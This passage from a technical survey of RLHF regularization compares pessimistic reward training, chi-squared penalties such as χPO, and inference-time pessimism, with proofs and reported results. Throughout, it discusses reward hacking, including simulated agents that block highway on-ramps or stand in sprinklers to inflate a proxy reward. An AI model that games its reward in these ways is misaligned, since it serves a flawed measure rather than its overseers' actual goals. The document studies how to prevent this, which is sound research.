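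### PET: best-of-N as the opponent

RPO keeps the KL penalty because the derivation needs the closed-form optimum. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, wanted to remove it, since they believe that it excludes good policies far from the reference. Training a full policy against a reward model that keeps changing is unstable, so they restrict the opponent to best-of-N. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), works as follows:

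1. Train a reward model on the comparisons in the usual way.
2. For each prompt in a batch, draw 64 responses from the supervised model and keep the one with the highest reward. Draw one more response from the baseline, which is the same supervised model at a lower temperature.
3. Subtract the baseline response's score from the winner's, add $w$ times the prediction loss on a batch of comparisons, and update the reward model to reduce the total.
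4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for one pass through the data, then train a policy on the finished reward model.

Step 2 solves the inner maximization exactly within the restricted class of best-of-N policies. These policies all draw N candidates from the same distribution and differ only in how they choose among them. Choosing by $r$ gives the highest $r$ for every set of candidates, so it maximizes the average $r$. The update in step 3 can also treat the chosen responses as fixed, because a small change to an optimal selection rule has no first-order effect on the average reward.

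The main theorem compares the final best-of-N policy with any other best-of-N policy $\pi$. It assumes that the candidate reward models include the true one and that all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. With high probability, the final policy's true reward falls short of $\pi$'s by at most an amount proportional to

$$\frac{(1+e^R)^2\,(C_\pi^2+1)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The coefficient $C_\pi$ measures coverage. It takes the error that a candidate reward model makes about $\pi$'s lead over the baseline, compares it with the model's error on pairs from the data, and finds the worst case over all candidates.

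The condition that $C_\pi$ be finite is hard to meet. In the example with A, B and C, candidate models can agree perfectly on A and B but disagree about C by any amount the limits allow. $C_\pi$ is then infinite for any policy that uses C at a different rate than the baseline. If the baseline is the reference policy, even a policy that never uses C fails the condition. That policy would meet the condition if the baseline were drawn from the reward data instead.

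The proof also requires the final reward model to be the worst case for the final policy when that policy is held fixed. A solution to the minimax problem may not have this property when responses tie for the top score, as B and C do. Xu and colleagues note that leaving out the KL term tightens their bound. But including it makes the best policy for each reward model unique, which prevents such ties.

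Best-of-N also keeps an implicit link to the base policy, because no response can become more than N times as likely as it was under the policy that supplies the candidates. With N = 64, response C could rise from 0.1% to at most 6.2%, however badly the reward model overrated it. A best-of-64 policy has a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats from the policy it samples from. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that best-of-N relies implicitly on KL regularization for its pessimism.

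### Removing the KL penalty

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia 1B for every policy and reward model. They ran PPO on the ordinary and the pessimistic reward model, each with and without a KL penalty of weight 0.05. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one, followed by the policy's divergence from the reference, in nats.

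| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

The supervised model won 25.6% of the time. Removing the penalty ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward, but it raised the win rate of the policy trained on the pessimistic reward by almost five points, even though that policy ended 114 nats from the reference. This is direct evidence that caution about the reward can come from something other than limiting distance from the reference, and that a policy can move very far from its reference without collapsing.

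The evidence that a pessimistic reward without the KL penalty is better than an ordinary reward with it is weaker. The two best results differ by only 0.6 points. With a second random seed added, the averages were 41.4% for the pessimistic reward and 40.5% for the ordinary one. The pessimistic policy had a clearer lead in direct comparisons, with 57.2% of the wins. Against DPO, which has the KL penalty built in, it won only 51.2%.

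The lower left cell suggests that pessimism can hurt performance. At similar distances from the reference, the policy trained on the pessimistic reward did four points worse than the one trained on the ordinary reward. Near the reference, where the ordinary reward model is fairly accurate, lowering scores may mostly remove useful information. However, the comparison used only one KL weight. Coste and colleagues got their best results from ensembles with a small KL penalty, so a weight well below 0.05 might have improved on both pessimistic runs.

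The theorem concerns best-of-N policies, so it does not cover the unpenalized PPO run, whose policy is 114 nats from the reference, far beyond what best-of-64 can reach. PET had lowered the scores only of responses that the supervised model produced within 64 tries. The good result therefore depends on how the reward model generalized from those responses to the very different ones that PPO found.

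Xu and colleagues also used the pessimistic reward for best-of-N itself, with the same N in fine-tuning and selection. The win rates were:

| Reward model | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| Pessimistic | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

PET's advantage was largest at N = 16 and smallest at N = 128, and the ordinary reward model showed no decline over this range. If PET helped only by preventing overoptimization, its advantage should have grown with N, so fine-tuning seems to have improved the ranking of ordinary responses as well.

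One way it could do so is by reducing biases. A later version of the work, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that the ordinary reward model favored long responses and that the pessimistic one showed little such bias. Unlike an ensemble, PET can reduce a bias without models disagreeing about it. It can lower the reward for any feature that selection favors, as long as doing so doesn't make the model predict the labels much worse, so a preference for length that labelers really have would remain.

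The second task was to continue movie reviews with positive sentiment. The sentiment model that generated the training preferences also served as the true reward. Over two seeds, PET with unpenalized PPO averaged 96.1%, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 92.0% for PPO with a KL penalty. PET's standard error was 2.2 points, so its lead over DPO is uncertain. On summaries, RPO averaged 33.6%, χPO (a relative of DPO with a chi-squared penalty) 38.2%, and DPO 37.5%.

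None of these tests measured abilities outside the trained task. A summarizer 114 nats from its supervised starting point may have lost many of those abilities, and nothing in the training, including the pessimistic reward, would have prevented it. A developer who removed the KL penalty because of this result would need another way to protect them.

### Pessimism about preferences

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) applies the minimax idea to preference models. A preference model takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first, without giving either a score. It can therefore represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Training becomes a game in which the policy tries to write responses that beat an opponent's.

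Pessimism in this game can lead the policy to give untested responses. Suppose response 1 always beats response 2, and nobody has compared either with response 3. A policy that always gives response 1 scores zero in the worst case, because the opponent can give response 3 and the preference model can rate it as the certain winner. Splitting evenly between responses 1 and 3 guarantees a score of at least one quarter, and no policy can guarantee more. The pessimistic policy therefore gives an untested response half the time. With a reward model, pessimism gives the untested response a low score, so the policy avoids it.

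Gupta and colleagues fix this by allowing the opponent only responses that the preference data cover. The best policy is then to give response 1 every time. They prove that people prefer the resulting policy to any covered policy with probability at least

$$\tfrac12-2\sqrt{C\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ limits how far the covered policies may depart from the data, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that two preference models consistent with the data can disagree, on average, about pairs like those in the data.

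Their practical algorithm, P3O, alternates between two updates. One improves the policy's chance of beating a moving average of its past versions. The other changes the preference model to reduce that chance, with a penalty for departing from its original predictions on pairs from the data. PRPO is the same algorithm with a reward model in place of the preference model. Both also keep a KL penalty on the policy with a separate weight, so a developer can set caution and closeness to the base model independently.

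The experiments used a 770-million-parameter T5 policy for Reddit summaries and an 8-billion-parameter PaLM policy for assistant dialogues. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the responses. The baselines were DPO, the policy-gradient method REINFORCE, and Nash-EMA, which is based on the same kind of game but without pessimism. The table shows how often the two pessimistic methods beat each baseline when the best checkpoints of each method are compared.

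| | DPO | REINFORCE | Nash-EMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O, summaries | 65% | 63% | 66% |
| PRPO, summaries | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| P3O, dialogues | 69% | 54% | 33% |
| PRPO, dialogues | 62% | 46% | 24% |

Nash-EMA's large lead in dialogues reflects the judge's preferences as much as the method's quality. Answers from Nash-EMA and REINFORCE were 40 to 50% longer than those from P3O and PRPO. More than half of Nash-EMA's answers and nearly all of REINFORCE's were lists. When Gupta and colleagues asked the judge to value concision as well as helpfulness, both pessimistic methods did far better against Nash-EMA.

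The pessimistic methods also produced summaries close to the average length of the preferred summaries in the data, while all three baselines wrote longer ones. REINFORCE wrote longer summaries even though its policy stayed closer to the reference in KL divergence than either pessimistic method's. Gupta and colleagues call KL regularization "a blunt tool", and this comparison supports them, since a limit on KL divergence would have stopped the better, pessimistic policies before it stopped REINFORCE's.

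The same runs provide little evidence about the restriction on the opponent, which Gupta and colleagues implement as an extra KL penalty that draws the opponent toward the preference data. They set that penalty's share to zero in the language model experiments because the reference policy and the data were similar. They tested the restriction only in small games with three responses, where it helped most when the undersampled response was both rare and bad.

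### Guarding against regret

Worst-case reward can be a poor target because it makes a policy cautious even when every alternative would lose just as much reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead minimize worst-case regret, which is how much less reward the policy gets than the best policy in hindsight. They use the Wasserstein distance to limit how far the true rewards can be from the proxy. In the version they implement, the changes to all the rewards for one prompt can total at most a budget $\delta$.

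Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and $\delta=2$. To maximize the worst-case reward, a policy should split its probability evenly between the top two, because the adversary will lower the reward of the most likely response by the full $\delta$. To minimize the worst-case regret, it should give the top response 75% and the second 25%. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, minimizing worst-case regret always yields at least as much true reward as maximizing worst-case reward.

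That condition excludes the error that most needs correcting. In the example with A, B and C, the proxy ranks C first and overrates it by 10 points. Even with a budget of 10, enough to cover the whole error, the regret-minimizing policy gives C 80% of the probability and B 20%, for an average true reward of −1.2. The budget is the same whether labelers rated a response a thousand times or never, so the method cannot single out C.

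In training, the method adds a bonus to the GRPO reward for responses with high $r-\delta\pi$, which are those with high scores and low probability. This spreads the policy over several strong candidates. Wang and colleagues leave out the KL penalty, which they call "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty proxy without repairing it. However, they still use KL divergence to set the budget, which grows in proportion to the policy's divergence from its starting point. They reason that the proxy becomes less reliable as the policy moves away, so the method still uses distance from the reference as a measure of uncertainty about the reward.

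They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on assistant prompts and measured how much the gold reward improved over the initial policy, averaged over five seeds. At its peak, the regret method had gained 1.43. GRPO's best gain was 1.27 and PPO's was 1.20, while the worst-case version never got above 0.79. An ensemble with a variance penalty peaked at 1.00, below plain PPO, unlike in Coste and colleagues' experiments. A simpler form of the regret method, which gives the whole bonus to one response, reached 1.17.

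These figures are peaks, and a developer can't tell when a run has peaked without the gold model. Wang and colleagues note that all the methods can deteriorate after drifting too far. None of the runs used an explicit KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small one would have prevented the decline.

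## Replacing or joining KL with the chi-squared divergence

Pessimistic training changes the reward model. A developer can instead change the penalty by replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence or using both.

Let $z=\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be the density ratio. The chi-squared divergence is half the average squared deviation of $z$ from 1 over the reference policy's responses:

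$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big]=\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[z]-1\big).$$

The two forms are equal because $z$ averages 1 under the reference, and averaging $z^2$ under the reference is the same as averaging $z$ under the policy. That last average is the coverage, so coverage equals $1+2\chi^2$.

Apart from a constant, the chi-squared divergence penalizes each response the policy produces by $z/2$, while KL penalizes it by $\log z$. For a response that has become 10 times as likely, the penalty is 5 under chi-squared and 2.3 under KL. For one that has become 1,000 times as likely, it is 500 under chi-squared and only 6.9 under KL.

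With $\eta$ as the weight of the chi-squared term and $\beta$ still the weight of the KL term, the general objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\eta\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

### Why chi-squared limits reward error

Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference's responses is $\varepsilon$. Its average error on a new policy's responses can be larger, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much:

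$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|r-r_{\text{true}}|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[z\,|r-r_{\text{true}}|\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[z^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(r-r_{\text{true}})^2\big]}=\varepsilon\sqrt{1+2\chi^2}.$$

If the coverage is 4, the policy's average error is at most $2\varepsilon$. The limit can't be tightened in general, because an error proportional to $z$ reaches it.

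KL gives no comparable limit. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward model makes a single mistake, overrating one response by 1. If the reference produces that response once in 10,000 tries, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. A policy 0.5 nats from the reference can produce it 8.6% of the time, for an average error of 0.086. If the response is ten thousand times rarer, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, but a policy at the same KL divergence can still produce it 3.5% of the time. The reward model is now 100 times more accurate as measured by $\varepsilon$, but the policy's average error is only about 2.5 times smaller. At a fixed chi-squared divergence, the limit on that error would be 100 times smaller. If the reward model's errors can be arbitrarily large, KL doesn't limit the policy's average error at all, a result from the theory of heavy-tailed rewards.

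The inequality also explains why subtracting a chi-squared penalty is a form of pessimism. Since the geometric mean of two numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean,

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1+2\chi^2}\;\le\;\eta\,\chi^2+\frac{\eta}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\eta},$$

and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{\text{true}}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\eta\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\frac{\eta}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\eta}.$$

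Only the first two terms on the right depend on the policy, so maximizing the penalized reward also maximizes a lower bound on the true reward. The chi-squared bound uses the average squared error, whereas the corresponding KL bound contains the average of an exponential of the error, which a few large overestimates can make enormous.

### The optimal policy

With the chi-squared penalty alone, the optimal policy is

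$$\pi(y|x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{r(x,y)-t}{\eta}\Big),$$

where the threshold $t$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The density ratio grows in a straight line with the reward, whereas under KL it grows exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then $t$ can't be lower than $-\eta$, so no response becomes more than $1+R/\eta$ times as likely. Under KL the limit is $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R=1$ and a weight of 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

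The difference is large in the example with responses A, B and C, where the reward model scores the worst response, C, at 8 and the best, B, at 2. The best KL penalty gives B a probability of 21% and C 3.8%, for an average true reward of 0.35. A chi-squared penalty with $\eta=0.206$ keeps C at about the same probability, 3.9%, but raises B to 96%, for an average of 1.84.

This success depends on the reference producing B 99 times as often as C. If it produced them equally often, the formula would give C more probability than B, even if labelers had rated B a thousand times and had never seen C. Like KL, the chi-squared divergence contains no information about labels. Rarity under the reference serves as its sign of uncertainty, and it uses that sign more effectively than KL does.

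### Hedging without preserving

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* with a prompt that has four possible responses. Labelers compare $n$ pairs of responses sampled from the reference model. The developer knows only that one of two reward functions is correct. Both give a decent response ½ and a poor response 0, but they differ in which of two rare responses gets 1 and which gets 0.

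With $n=10$, each rare answer has a reference probability of 5%. There is a 12% chance that neither appears among the 20 sampled responses. If neither does, the comparisons fit both reward functions equally well, and training may pick the wrong one. The table shows the resulting optimal policies when each penalty used has a weight of 0.1.

| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference | KL | Chi-squared | Both |
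|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 68.2% | 72.3% |
| Good but unrated | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.004% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Bad but unrated | 0 | 1 | 5% | 93.7% | 31.8% | 25.9% |
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.03% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The KL policy puts almost all the probability on the wrongly scored response. It also cuts the decent answer from 50% to 6%, even though labelers had ample opportunity to rate that answer and the reward model scores it correctly. Huang and colleagues connect this with DPO's known tendency to lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its training data, which happens often. In this example, the lost probability goes to a response that nobody rated. The chi-squared policy instead raises the probability of the decent answer above 50%.

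The same weight can make one penalty stronger than the other, so a fairer comparison tunes each weight separately. The best KL policy in this example uses $\beta\approx0.56$ and earns 0.34, while the best chi-squared policy uses $\eta=0.3$ and earns 0.42. Always giving the decent answer would earn 0.5. As $n$ grows, the rare answers become rarer and the best policy under each penalty gets closer to 0.5. At $n=10{,}000$, the best KL policy falls short by about 0.01 and the best chi-squared policy by about 0.0001. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that in some problems no value of $\beta$ gives a good result.

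Suppose the last response in the table stands for a skill that the reward doesn't measure, such as answering in French. The chi-squared policy cuts its probability from 40% to exactly zero, because the response's reward is below the threshold $t$. The chi-squared penalty would then have protected the policy against a reward error but removed the skill completely. KL does hardly better at this weight, leaving 0.03%, and using both penalties leaves only 1.6%.

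### From DPO to χPO

Huang and colleagues turn the combined penalty into a training method called χPO, which changes one line of DPO. The derivation follows the same steps. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero at the optimal policy gives

$$r(x,y)=\eta\,z+\beta\log z+\text{constant},$$

where the constant depends only on the prompt. DPO is the case $\eta=0$. In χPO the two weights are equal, so the right-hand side becomes $\beta\,\phi(z)$ plus the constant, with

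$$\phi(z)=z+\log z.$$

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant and leaves a supervised loss on preference pairs:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(z_w)-\beta\,\phi(z_l)\big),$$

where $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the density ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Because $z$ can become very large, χPO also clips the difference inside the sigmoid to between $-2R$ and $2R$.

Suppose the labels imply that one response deserves a reward 1 point higher than another that keeps its reference probability. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO fits this gap by making the better response $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ times as likely as it is under the reference model. With the extra $z$, χPO needs $z+\log z=11$, so it makes the response about 8.8 times as likely.

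The chi-squared term makes the policy cautious by keeping density ratios from rising above roughly $1+R/\beta$. The KL term keeps them from falling below roughly $e^{-R/\beta}$, so no response's probability reaches zero. The derivation requires this because a response's probability no longer determines its reward once that probability is zero, and the formula for $r$ fails.

Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee, up to constant factors, when the KL weight $\beta$ is any positive fraction of the chi-squared weight $\eta$, however small. A developer could therefore choose $\eta$ for caution and then set $\beta$, anywhere up to $\eta$, according to how much variety or fluency the policy should keep. The theorem doesn't help with choosing $\beta$, since it concerns only the true reward.

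### Single-policy and all-policy coverage

Under single-policy coverage, the amount of data a method needs to do about as well as some good policy $\pi$ depends only on how well the data cover $\pi$. Under all-policy coverage, it depends on the worst-covered policy the method could have chosen. In the four-response example, a policy that always gives the decent answer has a coverage value of 2, while one that always gives the bad unrated answer has a value of 20. A method with only an all-policy guarantee needs enough data for the value of 20, even to match the policy with a value of 2.

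A short argument shows how the chi-squared penalty achieves the better kind. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus $\eta\chi^2$, and let $C_\pi$ be the coverage value of the policy it has to match. The floor derived above applies to $\hat\pi$. Since $\hat\pi$ is optimal, replacing it with $\pi$ in the penalized proxy reward can only lower the floor. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz limit once more, this time to $\pi$, gives

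$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{\text{true}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r_{\text{true}}]\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}+\frac{\eta\,C_\pi}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\eta}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the coverage of $\hat\pi$, because the penalty on $\hat\pi$ cancels the error it could exploit. A large $\eta$ increases the middle term, which is the loss from holding back a good policy, while a small $\eta$ increases the last term, which is the loss from overoptimization. Choosing $\eta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{C_\pi}$ balances these two terms and limits the total loss to $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$.

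The theorem for χPO has the same form but includes the number of comparisons, $n$. With a well-chosen $\beta$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss relative to $\pi$ is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, which must include the optimum of the combined objective. $V$ is the largest reward difference between two responses that a candidate policy can imply. The factor $e^{2R}$ comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. When two responses differ greatly in quality, labelers almost always pick the better one, so their choices give little information about the size of the difference.

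The best $\beta$ depends on $C_\pi$, which nobody knows in advance. Setting $\beta$ using only the other quantities still works for every $\pi$ at once, but the loss then grows with $C_\pi$ rather than with its square root.

The guarantee does not carry over to preference models, which allow people's preferences to form cycles. Huang and colleagues construct two problems that differ only in people's preferences and that each have a well-covered best policy. Any method has an error of at least 1/8 on at least one of them, however much data it has. To know that a policy is hard to beat, a developer needs data on the responses that might beat it. An iterative version of χPO, in which the policy trains against its own previous versions, works under the intermediate condition that every policy has some nearly best reply that the data cover well.

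### When the reference did not write the rated responses

All these guarantees assume that the reference policy generated the rated responses. If the distribution $\mu$ of those responses differs from the reference policy, the $\varepsilon$ in the inequality is no longer the error that the developer measured.

Suppose the reference gives one response 10% of the time, but that response makes up only 0.001% of the reward data, and the reward model overrates it by 5. If every other score is correct, the root-mean-square error on the reward data is about 0.016. A policy that gives this response 20% of the time has a chi-squared divergence of 0.056 from the reference. With 0.016 for $\varepsilon$, the inequality would limit the policy's average error to 0.017, but the actual average error is 1.0.

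The algebra does not require the divergence to be measured from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A developer could measure the chi-squared term from $\mu$ and the KL term from the base model or the supervised model, which would separate caution from closeness completely. But the chi-squared term requires the probability that $\mu$ gives each response, which a developer can compute if the responses came from a few known models but not if people wrote them.

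### Results for χPO on summaries

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries, with a supervised Pythia 1B model as the reference. This model is newer than the dataset and generated none of its summaries, so the experiment doesn't meet the theorem's main assumption. The table shows win rates against a fixed baseline, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three seeds.

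| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is smaller than the standard error. χPO's advantage grows with longer training and a weaker penalty, and at $\beta=0.005$ DPO fails almost completely. In one two-pass run, DPO peaked after about half a pass and then declined, while χPO kept improving before leveling off.

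The lower rows overstate the benefit for a developer who tunes $\beta$. At the same $\beta$, χPO adds the chi-squared penalty to DPO's full KL penalty, so it always constrains the policy more, and its policies did stay closer to the reference in KL divergence. A DPO run with a larger $\beta$ might have closed much of the gap. At each method's best setting, the difference is 0.7 points. The experiment does show that χPO is much less sensitive to a badly chosen $\beta$ or to training for too long. This is useful when a developer can't measure the true reward and so can't use it to tune these settings.

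The theoretical case for χPO is stronger than the experimental one, because later comparisons haven't found a clear gain. Xu and colleagues wrote their own version of χPO because no code was available. In their comparison with PET, it scored less than a point above DPO on summaries and about two points below DPO on positive movie reviews, at 92.8%. Çağatan and Akgün mention in their study of entropy bonuses that they could not reproduce the chi-squared results, but they don't give settings or scores.

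### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies the chi-squared divergence beyond DPO-style training to reinforcement learning in general, including tasks with hand-written proxy rewards.

They define a proxy as a reward function that has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that a reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy earns. This definition is stricter than the usual one, because a policy whose true reward has peaked and begun to fall doesn't count as hacking until it does worse than the reference.

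A high correlation is easy to achieve and doesn't prevent reward hacking. In the example with A, B and C, the correlation under the reference is 0.87, because the reward model correctly scores the responses that make up 99.9% of what the reference produces. Yet the policy that maximizes the proxy always gives C, the worst response.

The definition leads to a guarantee by the same inequality. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference, starting from their averages there. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain has a variance of $1-\rho^2$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, moving to a new policy can raise the average of this part by at most $\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. The rest of any increase in the proxy must come from the true reward, so

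$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 2 standard deviations. If the chi-squared divergence is 2, the true reward must have risen by at least 1 standard deviation. If the divergence is 8, the lower bound is $-0.5$ standard deviations, so the true reward might have fallen. A stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty.

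The divergence in this bound compares the situations that two policies reach as well as the actions they take. For a chatbot that gives one response to a prompt, comparing situations adds nothing, because the policy doesn't influence which prompts arrive. It matters when actions have lasting effects. In one of the simulations, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference at every step, but over many steps the patients' glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

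There is no formula for the distribution of visited situations, so a second network learns to distinguish the policy's experience from the reference's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the density ratio, and the training program reduces the reward by a penalty based on this estimate.

The experiments covered five tasks. In the traffic task, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short journeys. A policy that maximizes the proxy makes self-driving cars block the highway on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway moves faster. In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy omits political downsides. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered. The language model task uses a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table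 gives the median true reward over five seeds, and higher is better. "Visited" means the penalty compares situations and actions together.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, visited | Chi-squared, visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
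| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

In the glucose and pandemic tasks, penalties on actions gave essentially no improvement over the reference with either divergence. Most of the gain in those tasks came from applying the penalty to visited situations instead. Switching from KL to chi-squared made a smaller difference, except in the tomato task, and did not always help. When the penalty compared situations without actions, KL gave the best pandemic result of all, −10.24 against −10.68 for chi-squared.

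On the language model task, the only one here that resembles ordinary RLHF, chi-squared scored 0.13 points higher than KL. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.07 for chi-squared and 0.27 for KL, so the lead is within the noise, although the steadier results may be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues also report that chi-squared worked over a wider range of weights. This agrees with the χPO results, where the main benefit was also tolerance of a poorly chosen weight. The scores in the table come from the best weight for each method, but a developer who can't see the true reward would have to guess that weight.

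The results matter mainly for language models that act as agents, taking many steps and using tools. A small change in such a model's choices can lead it into situations that the reference model rarely reached and where nobody has checked the reward.

### Pessimism at inference time

A developer can also apply the chi-squared penalty without training the policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that best-of-N has only one setting, N. Raising N makes the candidates more likely to include a good response. But best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely, so raising N also raises the upper bound on the average reward error, $\varepsilon\sqrt N$.

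They prove that the loss relative to a policy with coverage $C_\pi$ is at most of order

$$\frac{R\,C_\pi\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt N.$$

The first term falls as N grows, and the second rises without limit. Even with the best N, the loss shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and a matching example shows that best-of-N can't do better in general. No method can guarantee a loss below $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$, which shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, then $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is 0.01, ten times as large. Best-of-N reaches a rate proportional to $\varepsilon$, apart from a logarithmic factor, when the policy it has to match never makes any response much more likely than the reference does. This condition is much stronger than a low average density ratio.

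Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, samples from the optimal chi-squared policy:

1. Draw N responses from the reference and score them.
2. Find the threshold $t$ at which the average of $\max(0,\,r-t)$ over these responses equals $\eta$.
3. Draw new responses one at a time. Accept each with probability $(r-t)/(R-t)$ if its reward is above $t$, and reject it otherwise.
4. Return the first accepted response. If N draws produce none, return one further draw without checking it.

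In the example with A, B and C, setting $\eta=0.206$ puts the threshold at 0. The procedure then never accepts A, accepts B a quarter of the time and always accepts C. Since the reference produces B 99 times as often as C, B makes up 96% of the accepted responses. Best-of-N, by contrast, returns C whenever C appears among the candidates, which happens 63% of the time with N = 1,000.

The procedure needs about $R/\eta$ draws, times a logarithmic factor. Beyond that, more draws only make the sampling more accurate, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. With $\eta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{C_\pi}$, the guarantee matches the best possible loss up to a constant. The same kind of sampling for a KL-penalized policy could need as many as $e^{R/\beta}$ draws, because a response can become that many times as likely as it was under the base model.

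The design gives each purpose its own setting, with $\eta$ for caution and $N$ for the computing budget. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model can't forget anything. However, it can only choose among responses the reference model already produces reasonably often, and it has to repeat the sampling for every prompt.

On GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, for several reference models. The accuracy of inference-time pessimism rose and then stayed roughly level, and its proxy reward stopped increasing. In some settings it also beat the best accuracy that best-of-N reached at any N, but Huang and colleagues found that good results depend on choosing $\eta$ well. The method can also need many samples. Xu and colleagues tried it with 64 instead of the original 8,192 and got a low win rate. They left it out of their comparison because a test with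 so few samples probably underestimates its performance.

The guarantee again depends on the reward model's error under the reference, here for each prompt separately. The GSM8K experiment paired one existing reward model with several references, so the reward model's training data can't have matched all of them. The method still avoided the decline, which suggests that rarity under the reference can be a useful warning sign even when the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

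### A chi-squared term for data with ratings

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, study datasets that record how much better the preferred response is, as well as which one it is. Their method, RDPO, adds the rating $\hat r$ to the learned reward with a weight $\omega$, which should be larger when the ratings are more reliable. The same steps that lead to DPO then give the loss

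$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log z_w-\beta\log z_l-\omega\,(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\big).$$

Ratings help with the factor $e^{2R}$ because they directly give the size of the gap between two responses. With the right $\omega$, the error depends on whichever is more accurate, the ratings or the preferences, so bad ratings don't have to make the result worse than DPO's.

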